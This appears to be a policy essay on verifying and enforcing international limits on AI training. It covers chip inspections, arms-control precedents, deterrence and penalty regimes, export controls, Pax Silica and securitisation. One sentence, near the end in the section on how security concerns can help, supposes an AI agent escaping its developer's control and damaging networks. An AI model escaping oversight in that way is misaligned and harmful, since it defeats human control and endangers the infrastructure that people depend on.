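Ansari estimates that the critical on-chip methods will take 18 months to four years to develop, and allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If development began in April 2026, the chips would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034. Nobody can sensibly extrapolate METR's trend that far, but even much slower progress would leave inspectors with methods designed for a very different kind of AI.

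The second four years may be too pessimistic an estimate, because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast that older chips soon become a small share of it. Inspectors would still have to find those older chips. AI systems could also speed up the development of verification methods, as they have other engineering. On-chip methods would benefit less, because factories and new generations of chips take time.

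The sensible order is therefore to start with inspections and interviews, then add taps and sensors, and treat secure chips as a later improvement. States could begin the technical work before they agree on any limit. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP). IFP recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

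Nuclear testing offers a good precedent for rivals testing verification methods together. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 that limited the size of underground tests, but they didn't ratify it for years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. In 1988 their scientists measured one explosion at each other's test sites to compare methods, and the treaty entered into force two years later with much stronger verification. American and Chinese engineers could similarly train a small model on public data in a shared data centre, with each side trying to hide extra computation from the other's instruments. This would show both sides how much cheating the instruments miss, without requiring either to reveal a valuable model.

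## Why states resist inspection and how violations could be punished

A verification method can work well in a test and still be unacceptable to the government whose data centre it monitors. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that even a state that intends to comply may refuse to provide evidence of its compliance, because evidence that reassures a rival can also help that rival win a war or an arms race.

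### The transparency-security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman ask why rival states rarely agree to maintain the same balance of power for less money, as they could in principle. Governments spent about 2.2% of the world's output on their militaries in 2016. A state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect it, so fear of secret cheating does not fully explain why such agreements are rare.

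Their model has one state that could arm and another that monitors it. The level of monitoring, t, is the probability that the monitor detects secret arming. Monitoring has to be good enough that cheating is not worth trying. It must also reveal so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the deal than exploit what it has learned. If t_min is the lowest level that deters cheating and t_max is the highest level the inspected state can safely accept, a deal is possible only when

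t_min ≤ t_max

Suppose a deal needs inspections with at least a 70% chance of detecting cheating, but any inspections with more than a 50% chance would also show a rival how to destroy the inspected state's air defences. No deal is possible under those conditions. If engineers find a way to detect cheating that reveals less, inspections with up to an 80% chance of detection might become safe for the inspected state, and any level between 70% and 80% would work.

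A deal needs more monitoring when a state could arm quickly or would gain a lot from arming. But if monitoring revealed nothing of military value, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting cheating was. With perfect monitoring, neither would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of arming.

In the model, everybody learns at once when a secret weapons effort succeeds, because the state wants to use its new strength as leverage. This assumption fits AI badly, because a government could use a secret AI system for research or hacking for months without telling anyone. A deal on AI would therefore probably need better monitoring than the model implies.

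### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, United Nations inspectors had to establish whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended those programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits to presidential palaces and to its Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing weapons work and protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Coe and Vaynman cite evidence that the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

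Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could track them without inspections. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspectors, since a government could quickly turn commercial aircraft and civilian mechanics to military use. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run low. The minister in charge of the navy worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

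The talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles show how a new inspection method can make a deal possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The negotiators settled on more limited access, including a sensor at one Soviet missile plant that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

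Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The evidence on Iraq and interwar Britain is strong because it includes records of what leaders said in private. The evidence on the missile treaty is less conclusive because both superpowers came to see the security risk as mild shortly before they agreed, and they may have reassessed it partly because they wanted a deal.

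### Technologies that are hard to tell apart

Vaynman and Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that two features of a technology affect these limits. One is distinguishability, how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. If the two look alike, inspectors need more access, so t_min rises. The other is integration, how widely armies and businesses use the technology. When use is widespread, inspectors also learn about much else, so t_max falls.

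Examples of the four combinations are:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: several treaties | Warships, tanks and aircraft: treaties with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites since 1970: no limits on the weapons themselves |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right group the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they became more capable. In 1967, when spacecraft could do only a few things, states banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft able to dock with a satellite and repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could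 expose sensitive American technology.

Nuclear power plants and bomb programmes are also hard to tell apart, but states accepted inspections because inspecting a nuclear site reveals little about the rest of a country's army or economy. In 1967, for example, West Germany worried that inspectors might steal its nuclear industry's secrets, but it did not mention wider military risks and saw an advantage in showing Moscow that it had no bomb.

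Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into 29 historical episodes and found strong support for their theory in 23. They coded the episodes themselves, and states had little reason to want limits on some technologies in the dead zone anyway, such as motor vehicles. Vaynman and Volpe expect controls on military AI to face insurmountable obstacles, because software gives few outward signs of its purpose and will be part of almost everything.

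That forecast goes beyond their data, which exclude components such as microprocessors and enabling technologies such as electricity. It also applies less well to some rules, such as the 10^26 notification rule, which covers civilian and military training runs alike, so inspectors would not have to work out what a model was for. They would still need to distinguish training from other work, on chips also used by banks, hospitals and perhaps intelligence agencies.

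### What AI inspectors might reveal

The trade-off is different for each kind of information about an AI project:

| Information | Why inspectors might want it | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | To test what the model can do | Run the model itself |
| Training methods | To check records of a run | Train an equally good model with less compute |
| Data centre locations | To count chips | Plan an attack or sabotage |

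Weights are the most dangerous to expose because a thief gets the finished product. Stolen weights also keep working, whereas intelligence about an air base becomes less useful when the aircraft move. But weights are a large file, so guards can protect them by searching inspectors for drives and cutting network connections. Training methods are harder to protect because the most important idea behind a model might take a minute to explain, and an inspector could remember it.

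Satellites can already find large data centres such as Huawei's at Horinger, so declaring their locations gives away little that a rival's intelligence service doesn't know. Declaring a hidden or military site would reveal more. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be easier to accept at civilian companies in open societies, which have fewer secrets on site. If so, the trade-off would be milder for most American data centres than for Chinese ones with close ties to the state.

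### Chatham House's objection

Chatham House, a British think tank, thinks that enforceable agreements on AI are currently "politically untenable" for both Washington and Beijing. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through an international agreement when it could regulate them at home, and that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House expects that a durable system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination.

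The argument about the United States overlooks that an agreement could restrain both American and Chinese companies, while American law cannot restrain Chinese ones. The United States accepted limits on its own missiles to get limits on Soviet ones. It would have a similar reason to accept limits on AI if it came to fear Chinese models enough, but it does not yet seem to.

Hostility between the two governments does not rule out an agreement either. A War on the Rocks analysis of a broad range of arms control experience finds that agreements are possible in tense periods as well as calm ones. Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first strategic arms agreements in May 1972, less than three weeks after the United States began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

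China's objection depends on what inspectors need to see. To check the 10^26 rule, they need to know how much computation was used, which does not require handing over a model. The hashes, neutral data centre and network taps described earlier are all meant to work like the sensor at the Soviet missile plant, letting inspectors check one fact while keeping everything else hidden.

Confidential reporting would also help. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. States already send the agency itemised lists of their nuclear material in confidence. Krawec suggests that AI developers could similarly list their chips, servers, network equipment and cooling systems, but rates the idea's current feasibility as low because no central body has the power to demand such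 a list. To keep the lists confidential, the body would also have to keep spies out, which the UN inspectors in Iraq failed to do.

Some Chinese experts are willing to discuss the subject, including some who helped write the paper by Shih and colleagues, which also considers how the two countries could develop verification equipment that both trust. Their involvement shows that the topic is not taboo in China, but it does not show what the Chinese government would sign.

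Secret-preserving inspection does not answer every part of the objection. Verifying a limit on what models can do, unlike a limit on compute, would require testers to run the models, and no government has yet entrusted the weights of its best models to a foreign or neutral facility. Inspectors searching for undeclared sites would also have to enter military bases and intelligence buildings to confirm that they contain no AI chips, a demand much like asking to see Saddam Hussein's palaces. Coe and Vaynman describe the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as providing for comprehensive monitoring of civilian nuclear plants but not of the military bases where weapons work had reportedly taken place. An AI agreement might have to make a similar compromise and rely on national technical means to monitor such places.

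The last part is political will. Better instruments can lower the price of an agreement, but they do not make a government want one.

### A simple deterrence condition

Iklé's point that detection deters only if the consequences outweigh the gains can be written as a condition. In the simplest version, a state is deterred when

p × F > g × m

where p is the probability of detection, F is the penalty, g is the gain from each month of cheating and m is the number of months before detection. Suppose that the penalty is 10 and the monthly gain is 1. If detection takes six months, cheating is worth 6, so the chance of detection must exceed 60%. If it takes two months, 20% is enough. Faster detection can therefore make up for less reliable detection. With a delay of ten months or more, even certain detection would not deter.

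These numbers are only illustrative. Nobody knows what a month's lead in AI is worth to a government, or how to express sanctions in the same units. But the condition makes it easy to see the effect of two common problems. If the other parties act on only half of the violations they detect, the expected penalty halves and the required chance of detection doubles. If an honest state faces a 20% risk of punishment through a false alarm, it has less to lose by cheating, and the chance of detection must be 20 percentage points higher:

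| Delay before detection | Punishment always follows | Punishment follows half the time | 20% risk of wrongful punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 40% |
| Six months | Above 60% | Deterrence impossible | Above 80% |

Coe and Vaynman also argue that false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state may face punishment even when it complies.

The condition leaves out a lot:

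- The gain is unlikely to be steady. A 90-day training run is worth little until it finishes, so inspectors who find it after two months may prevent nearly all of the gain, while those who find it after four have missed their chance.
- Detection may not end the gain, because the violator can keep a copy of the model. A cheat that nobody ever detects also continues to benefit, and here the condition counts the same few months either way.
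- Leaders may gamble. A government that thinks it is losing a decisive race might accept a very high chance of punishment.
- The penalty also costs those who impose it, so a violator may doubt that they will.

The condition also assumes that others impose the penalty after a violation. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state instead gives the monitored state a better settlement of their other disputes as a reward for complying, and withdraws it if it detects cheating. This threat is easier to believe than a new penalty because the monitoring state only has to stop making concessions.

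### How existing regimes punish violations

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, distinguish enforcement that blocks violations in advance from enforcement that punishes them afterwards. Tax authorities do both when they withhold tax from wages and later pursue people who underpaid. For AI, licences to buy chips would work in advance, while fines and seizures would come afterwards. The paper has a co-author from PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, and names the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes among its models. Those two rely heavily on punishment afterwards, and it has often been slow:

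| Regime | Who decides on penalties | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards (IAEA) | UN Security Council | Sanctions |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Member states, or the Security Council in grave cases | Loss of rights as a member; sanctions |
| Montreal Protocol | Its parties | Trade restrictions, loss of privileges |
| Financial Action Task Force | Its members, by consensus | A public list that makes banks wary |

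The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its obligations and report it to the Security Council, but only the Council can order all states to impose sanctions. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment site in August 2002, but the board did not report Iran to the Council until February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. The board reported North Korea in February 2003, but the Council did not impose sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. When the board reported Syria in 2011, the Council did nothing. The United States and China can each veto Council sanctions, so this route could not punish either of them.

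More recent events in Iran may make other governments warier of inspection. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Iran accused the agency of helping to justify the attack and within weeks suspended cooperation with inspectors. Whether or not the accusation is fair, a government deciding whether to declare its data centres will notice that the targets included declared sites.

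The chemical weapons body has a similar record. In 2020 its investigators concluded that Syria's air force had used chemical weapons in March 2017. Member states suspended Syria's right to vote in April 2021, four years after the attacks and too late to affect the fighting. For at least the convention's first 25 years, no member requested one of the short-notice inspections it allows.

The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members works better partly because nobody has to prove a violation or vote on a state's conduct. The parties have been more lenient with members that fall behind. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss its deadline, they restricted its exports of ozone-depleting chemicals, and foreign donors paid to close the factories that made them. Russia objected to the restrictions but ended production in 2000.

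Even under this regime, cheating can go unnoticed for years. Scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of a banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down and emissions fell, without any formal penalty. Exposure was enough because Beijing did not consider a few illegal factories worth a diplomatic dispute, but it would consider a leading AI project worth one.

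The Financial Action Task Force's standards on money laundering are not legally binding, but many governments reform quickly to get off its "grey list" of countries with weak controls. It also publishes a "black list" of the worst cases. Banks treat customers from listed countries as riskier, which makes payments and loans more expensive. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

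A comparable list for AI might name countries that refuse inspections, and chip sellers and cloud providers might then apply extra checks to customers there. The list would not need a treaty or a Security Council vote. But the Task Force is much more willing to list small economies than large ones. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, yet by late 2025 it had not put Russia on either list, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

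### Do enforcement terms make treaties work?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the broadest statistical test of this in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched 11 databases, checked 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured the effects of treaties, Hoffman says on the website of Democracy Without Borders, a group that promotes global democracy. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to combine statistically, according to a member of the team in the magazine Nautilus. The analysis covered 53 treaties. The team converted the results to a common scale so that it could compare, say, a change in trade with a change in child labour.

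*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary of their own research, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall. For these treaties, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, were the only design choice that showed promise of making them more effective. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

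This suggests, though only tentatively, that verification alone may achieve little. Governments choose which treaties get enforcement terms and may accept them mostly where they already intend to comply, which would make those treaties look more effective even if the penalties did nothing. The 53 treaties are also only those that had been studied quantitatively, out of more than 250,000 in existence. And "transparency" covers measures as different as periodic reports on children's rights and missile counts. Poirier and Hoffman themselves call for better and broader evidence.

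"Enforcement" is also a somewhat loose term. The review's published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, gave legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" as examples. These measures are quite different, so a negotiator could not use a combined result to choose between them.

Others are more optimistic about softer methods. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a commentary on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, cites research finding that various mechanisms secured compliance even with soft law. It still calls for independent review alongside self-reporting, because states can manipulate their own reports.

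The success of trade treaties may not transfer to AI. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that trade agreements exchange benefits, so each member has its own reason to object when another breaks the rules. Human rights treaties lack this exchange, so they are enforced mainly through reports and complaints. A limit on AI training is reciprocal in one sense, since each side holds back because the other does. But the equivalent of withdrawing a trade concession is to resume training, which harms everybody if training is as dangerous as supporters of the limit believe.

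### The enforcement terms of a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the level in the notification rule, and require owners to move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities.

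The treaty's enforcement terms are unusually severe. If there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence, the parties may take "protective actions" against it, even if it never joined. Except in emergencies, they must first try measures such as trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. They may then seize chips, sabotage the project through cyberattacks or destroy its facilities by military force. The parties promise not to retaliate against a proportionate action on their own territory. A state may withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it must help inspectors confirm that it will be unable to build dangerous AI afterwards.

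The draft treaty addresses problems that caused other regimes to fail. Permanent members of the Security Council cannot veto action, and a state that leaves the treaty is still not free to do as it likes. The draft relies mainly on preventing violations, which makes sense if the first successful one could do irreversible harm.

A single government may decide that the evidence is good enough to start bombing. The Reagan administration could not convince its allies about Yellow Rain, and the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons in 2003. Under this treaty, a similar mistake could start a war over a data centre that was only handling customers' queries. The UN Charter also takes precedence over other treaties, so the parties could not give themselves a legal right to attack a state that had not joined. A nuclear power is also unlikely to accept a strike on its territory just because it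 once promised to. The military clause is therefore most credible against weaker countries, which are the least likely to build the most advanced models.

### Punishing a state that controls the chips

The obvious penalty against most countries is to cut off their supply of chips. The United States and its partners could do this because they are home to Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Sellers could also withhold repairs and software updates.

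Cutting off a country's supply of new chips would penalize it gradually, because its installed chips would keep working. World capacity is doubling every seven months, so a country that had been keeping pace and then received no new chips for 14 months would have a quarter of the capacity it would otherwise have had. That is a serious loss, but a violator needs only three months for a 10^26-operation training run.

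China is harder to punish in this way because the United States already restricts its access to advanced chips. The United States could still close remaining routes, such as smuggling and foreign cloud services, but it is trying to do that anyway. Easing the existing restrictions as a reward might be more useful. The United States could permit some sales to China while inspections go well and stop them after a violation, which is roughly the bargain in Coe and Vaynman's model. Many in Washington would dislike this because China would keep the chips it had already received.

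If the United States were the violator, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together do great damage to American AI companies, because each controls an essential stage of chip production. But all four depend on American protection, and it is difficult to imagine Taiwan cutting off the country it counts on in a war with China. China could more easily punish the United States by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many high-technology products need. When it restricted several of them in 2025, American manufacturers soon complained of shortages. If China did this to punish a violation, it would lose sales and encourage other countries to open their own mines.

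If the United States or China proved that the other had violated an agreement, it would most likely respond by resuming the training it had given up. Iklé would have called this restorative, and his complaint applies, since the violator keeps its head start and loses only an agreement it was already breaking. The threat of this response might deter a government that values the agreement and expects to be caught within weeks. Some American strategists doubt that this is enough and would rather threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds.

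## What changes when AI is treated as critical infrastructure

A threat to sabotage a rival's AI project only makes sense if governments regard the technology as vital to their security, and increasingly they do. They protect data centres much as they protect power stations, control exports of models as well as chips, and form alliances around the supply chain. Treating AI this way makes a binding agreement harder to reach because officials have more secrets to keep from inspectors. But it also gives leaders two things an agreement would need: a reason to take AI seriously and more power over their own companies.

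### How an issue becomes a matter of security

The standard account of securitisation is *Security* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Governments handle most problems through ordinary politics, with budgets, debates and votes. Securitisation happens when someone presents a problem as a threat to survival, too urgent for the usual rules, and an audience accepts the claim. Analysing a case means asking who declares the threat, what they say is in danger, who has to believe them and which exceptional measures follow.

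Officials usually make the claim about AI, but scientists and company leaders make it too, and they do not all agree about who is in danger. The governments that met at Bletchley in 2023 were worried about catastrophic harm to people in general, while American officials who defend chip controls are mostly worried about harm to the United States. This difference matters a lot for agreements, because the Chinese government is a possible partner if AI endangers everyone but the threat if the danger is Chinese AI.

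Securitisation can fail if its audience rejects the claim that a technology is a security threat. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Software companies and cryptographers objected that this hurt American business while foreigners could get encryption elsewhere, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) expects attempts to securitise commercial AI to meet similar resistance, because people who use a system every day have their own view of its dangers. Hardly anyone has direct experience of a rival's secret military AI, so officials' warnings about it meet less resistance. Max thinks securitisation is more likely to succeed as AI comes closer to giving a decisive military advantage, as governments classify more of its development, and when two countries already see each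 other as rivals.

Thierry Balzacq argued in 2005 that securitization theory leaves the audience's role too vague. This is a problem for AI because a government can often impose an export control without a vote or public argument, which makes it hard to say whose acceptance it needed. The theory also leaves open whether a threat is real, but a model that can break into hospital networks is dangerous whatever politicians call it.

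### AI inside infrastructure and AI as infrastructure

"AI and critical infrastructure" can refer to two quite different problems:

| | AI used inside infrastructure | AI protected as infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Software that helps to run a power grid | A data centre, its chips or a model's weights |
| Main worry | The software makes a mistake | Somebody destroys, steals or cuts off the asset |
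| Usual response | Testing, documentation, human oversight | Guards, secrecy, export controls |
| Attitude to outside inspectors | They make the system safer | They may be spies |

The EU's AI Act deals mostly with AI used inside infrastructure. It classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. The Act's preamble gives the example of systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, which can themselves be infrastructure for AI.

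Suppose a bank uses AI to decide who gets a loan. The bank's regulator needs to see how the model works if it discriminates, but a missile strike on its data centre would cause the same outage however good the model was. Rules for the model can spread through standards and shared tests, as described earlier, without exposing many military secrets. Protecting the building, the chips and the weights is much closer to national defence, and an agreement on AI training would also have to cover all three.

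### Data centres as protected sites and as targets

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, the first addition to the category since 2015. A team of officials now monitors threats to them, and operators get priority access to government cyber security experts and help working with the emergency services. This was closer to ordinary politics than to securitisation, because ministers did not take over any sites or claim emergency powers. Critical infrastructure can also still be open to international inspection. Nuclear power stations are classed as critical almost everywhere, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects many of them.

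In March 2026, during the war that followed American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. Cloud services failed, including some that banks relied on, and Amazon advised customers in the region to move their work elsewhere.

The laws of war protect civilian property unless it makes an effective contribution to military action. A large cloud data centre can serve a hospital, a shop and an air force at the same time, so an attacker can often argue that it is a lawful target. The strikes have given governments more reason both to agree on protection for data centres and to hide the most important ones.

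### Export controls move from chips to models

American export controls on AI used to apply mainly to hardware. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order the same month called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

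The June order mostly fits the theory. A government department, acting in the name of national security, took the exceptional step of making a company withdraw commercial products for 19 days. But it is hard to identify an audience that had to agree. Congress did not vote on the order, and foreign customers had no say. The Euronews commentary *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026) appeared while the models were still unavailable.

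On 16 October, China proposed its own controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one purpose was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

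Both governments now claim the right to decide which AI may leave the country. An international agreement could use parts of their export licensing systems, since a licensing office has to collect information about models and their developers. But each office collects it for one government and looks mainly at what crosses the border, and a secret domestic training run would not need an export licence.

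### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States has also organised its partners through Pax Silica, the group on AI supply chains it launched in December 2025. Seven countries signed the founding declaration, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* reports that the group had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by the end of a second summit in June 2026. It also lists the usual criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

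Ten countries went further on 15 November 2026 by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom (Times of Oman, *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration*, 2026). They agreed that economic security is fundamental to national security and promised to work together to protect two kinds of asset.

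One kind is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials, knowledge and manufacturing capabilities. A technology can qualify if its theft or transfer would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. The other kind is critical infrastructure, which includes ports, transport, communications, energy networks and digital platforms. The signatories also proposed five working groups:

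- policies that favour innovation
- adoption of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the supply chain
- safe harbours and supply-chain security hubs
- security and resilience

The declaration does not seem to bind anyone to a specific action. Guancha's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no legally binding system for restricting exports to China. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, had called the founding declaration non-binding, and the new one looks non-binding too. On the scale used earlier, it scores low on obligation and precision, and it delegates nothing to a third party.

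The EU joined Pax Silica in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), but Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) describes European concerns in November about vague definitions and the EU's freedom to make its own rules. According to Guancha, some member states feared that broad terms would let Washington press them into new restrictions. They had reason to be wary, because the Biden administration had planned in 2025 to limit some EU countries' access to advanced chips. The Commission also wanted the text to clarify that "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term, meant artificial intelligence, and the final version has a footnote saying so for some participants.

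The Commission did not get authority from the member states in time for the ceremony. American officials expected it to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands.

China's official response was mild. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and objected to "exclusive groupings". Asked whether the agreement would affect the coming meeting between Xi and Trump, Mao said only that the two sides were in communication. State media were harsher. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of blockading the AI supply chain and argued that excluding China would raise their own companies' costs and slow innovation.

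It is too early to say how much the group will do. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the State Department announced that it intends to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but this does not mean Congress has provided the money. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines have also protested against a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026).

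### How security concerns block agreement

Secrecy spreads from military projects to the ordinary rules around them. In early November the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Other governments cannot rely on American tests or match their own to them without knowing what the tests involve. The trade-off between transparency and security also gets worse as intelligence agencies move work into commercial data centres, because an inspector counting chips there may learn about that work.

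Security exemptions take AI systems outside the rules altogether. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. It does apply if the developer also sells the system for civilian use. The exemption reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exclusion. The difficulty is that the exemption can grow without anyone amending it. If 5 of 50 large training runs were for national security this year and 25 of 50 were next year, the same law would cover 25 runs instead of 45.

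Governments that see AI as a source of power also care who gains more from a deal. Joseph Grieco put this into a simple formula in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988):

U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is what a state gains, W is what its rival gains, and k measures how much the state minds a gap in the rival's favour. Suppose the United States would gain 4 and China 6 from exchanging methods for testing AI. If k is 1, the deal is worth 2 to the United States. If k is 3, it is worth −2, and the United States refuses a deal that would have made it better off. The break-even point is k = 2. If the negotiators can rearrange the terms so that each side gains 5, the deal is worth 5 to both, however large k is.

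Duncan Snidal showed in 1991 that worries about relative gains matter less when many states are involved, because falling slightly behind one of them is less dangerous. His finding applies less well to AI, because the two leading powers mostly compare themselves with each other.

Clubs such as Pax Silica add to the problem because they are meant to strengthen one side. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete with China. Even the group's useful tools may look hostile to outsiders. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system starting in Panama that would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky cargo. A treaty that tracked chips could use something similar. But if the records go only to the United States and its partners, China will reasonably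 see the system as a way to enforce export controls against it.

Pax Silica may also make its members less likely to regulate AI strictly. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed its declaration favouring pro-growth policies over strict rules on AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

### How security concerns can help

Technical officials can discuss AI for years without deciding anything, because they lack the authority to make concessions. Leaders have that authority, but they spend their time on what they consider urgent. Talks on a nuclear test ban began in 1958 but had not produced a treaty by October 1962, when the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. Kennedy and Khrushchev then became personally involved, and their governments signed a partial ban in August 1963.

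Securitisation also gives governments more control over companies. A president who promised to limit AI training would need some way to make American developers comply. The June order against Anthropic suggests that the government can act within days. It is only a partial precedent, because export law covers transfers abroad and to foreign nationals, and might not let officials forbid a domestic training run. But a government that already licenses releases in practice is better able to keep a promise about them than one that leaves companies alone.

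Rival states share some of the dangers. Chinese cloud companies also have data centres in the Gulf, and an AI agent that escapes its developer's control could damage networks in either country. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs on 10 November 2026, states that no single state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks. A government that accepts this can gain from a rival's better security, which reduces k in Grieco's formula.

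Governments can also build on existing norms. In 2015 a group of UN experts that included Americans, Russians and Chinese agreed on eleven voluntary norms for states' behaviour in cyberspace. Under one, states should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure serving the public. Under others, they should protect their own infrastructure and help when another state's comes under attack. The General Assembly called on all members to follow the norms, and governments reaffirmed them in 2021.

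Governments that designate data centres as critical infrastructure, as Britain has, can argue that the norm against cyberattacks on such infrastructure already protects those centres. But the norm is voluntary, states decide for themselves what counts as critical, and cyberattacks on infrastructure have continued. It also covers only cyber operations, so it would not have applied to Iran's drones.

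India and Pakistan have a stronger arrangement for nuclear sites. In 1988 they signed a binding agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, despite several armed clashes. A similar agreement on data centres would give both sides some protection and produce the declarations that inspectors need to start counting chips. A state might still leave its most important site off the list, but then the agreement would not protect that site.

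### Whether strategic AI is outside any regime complex

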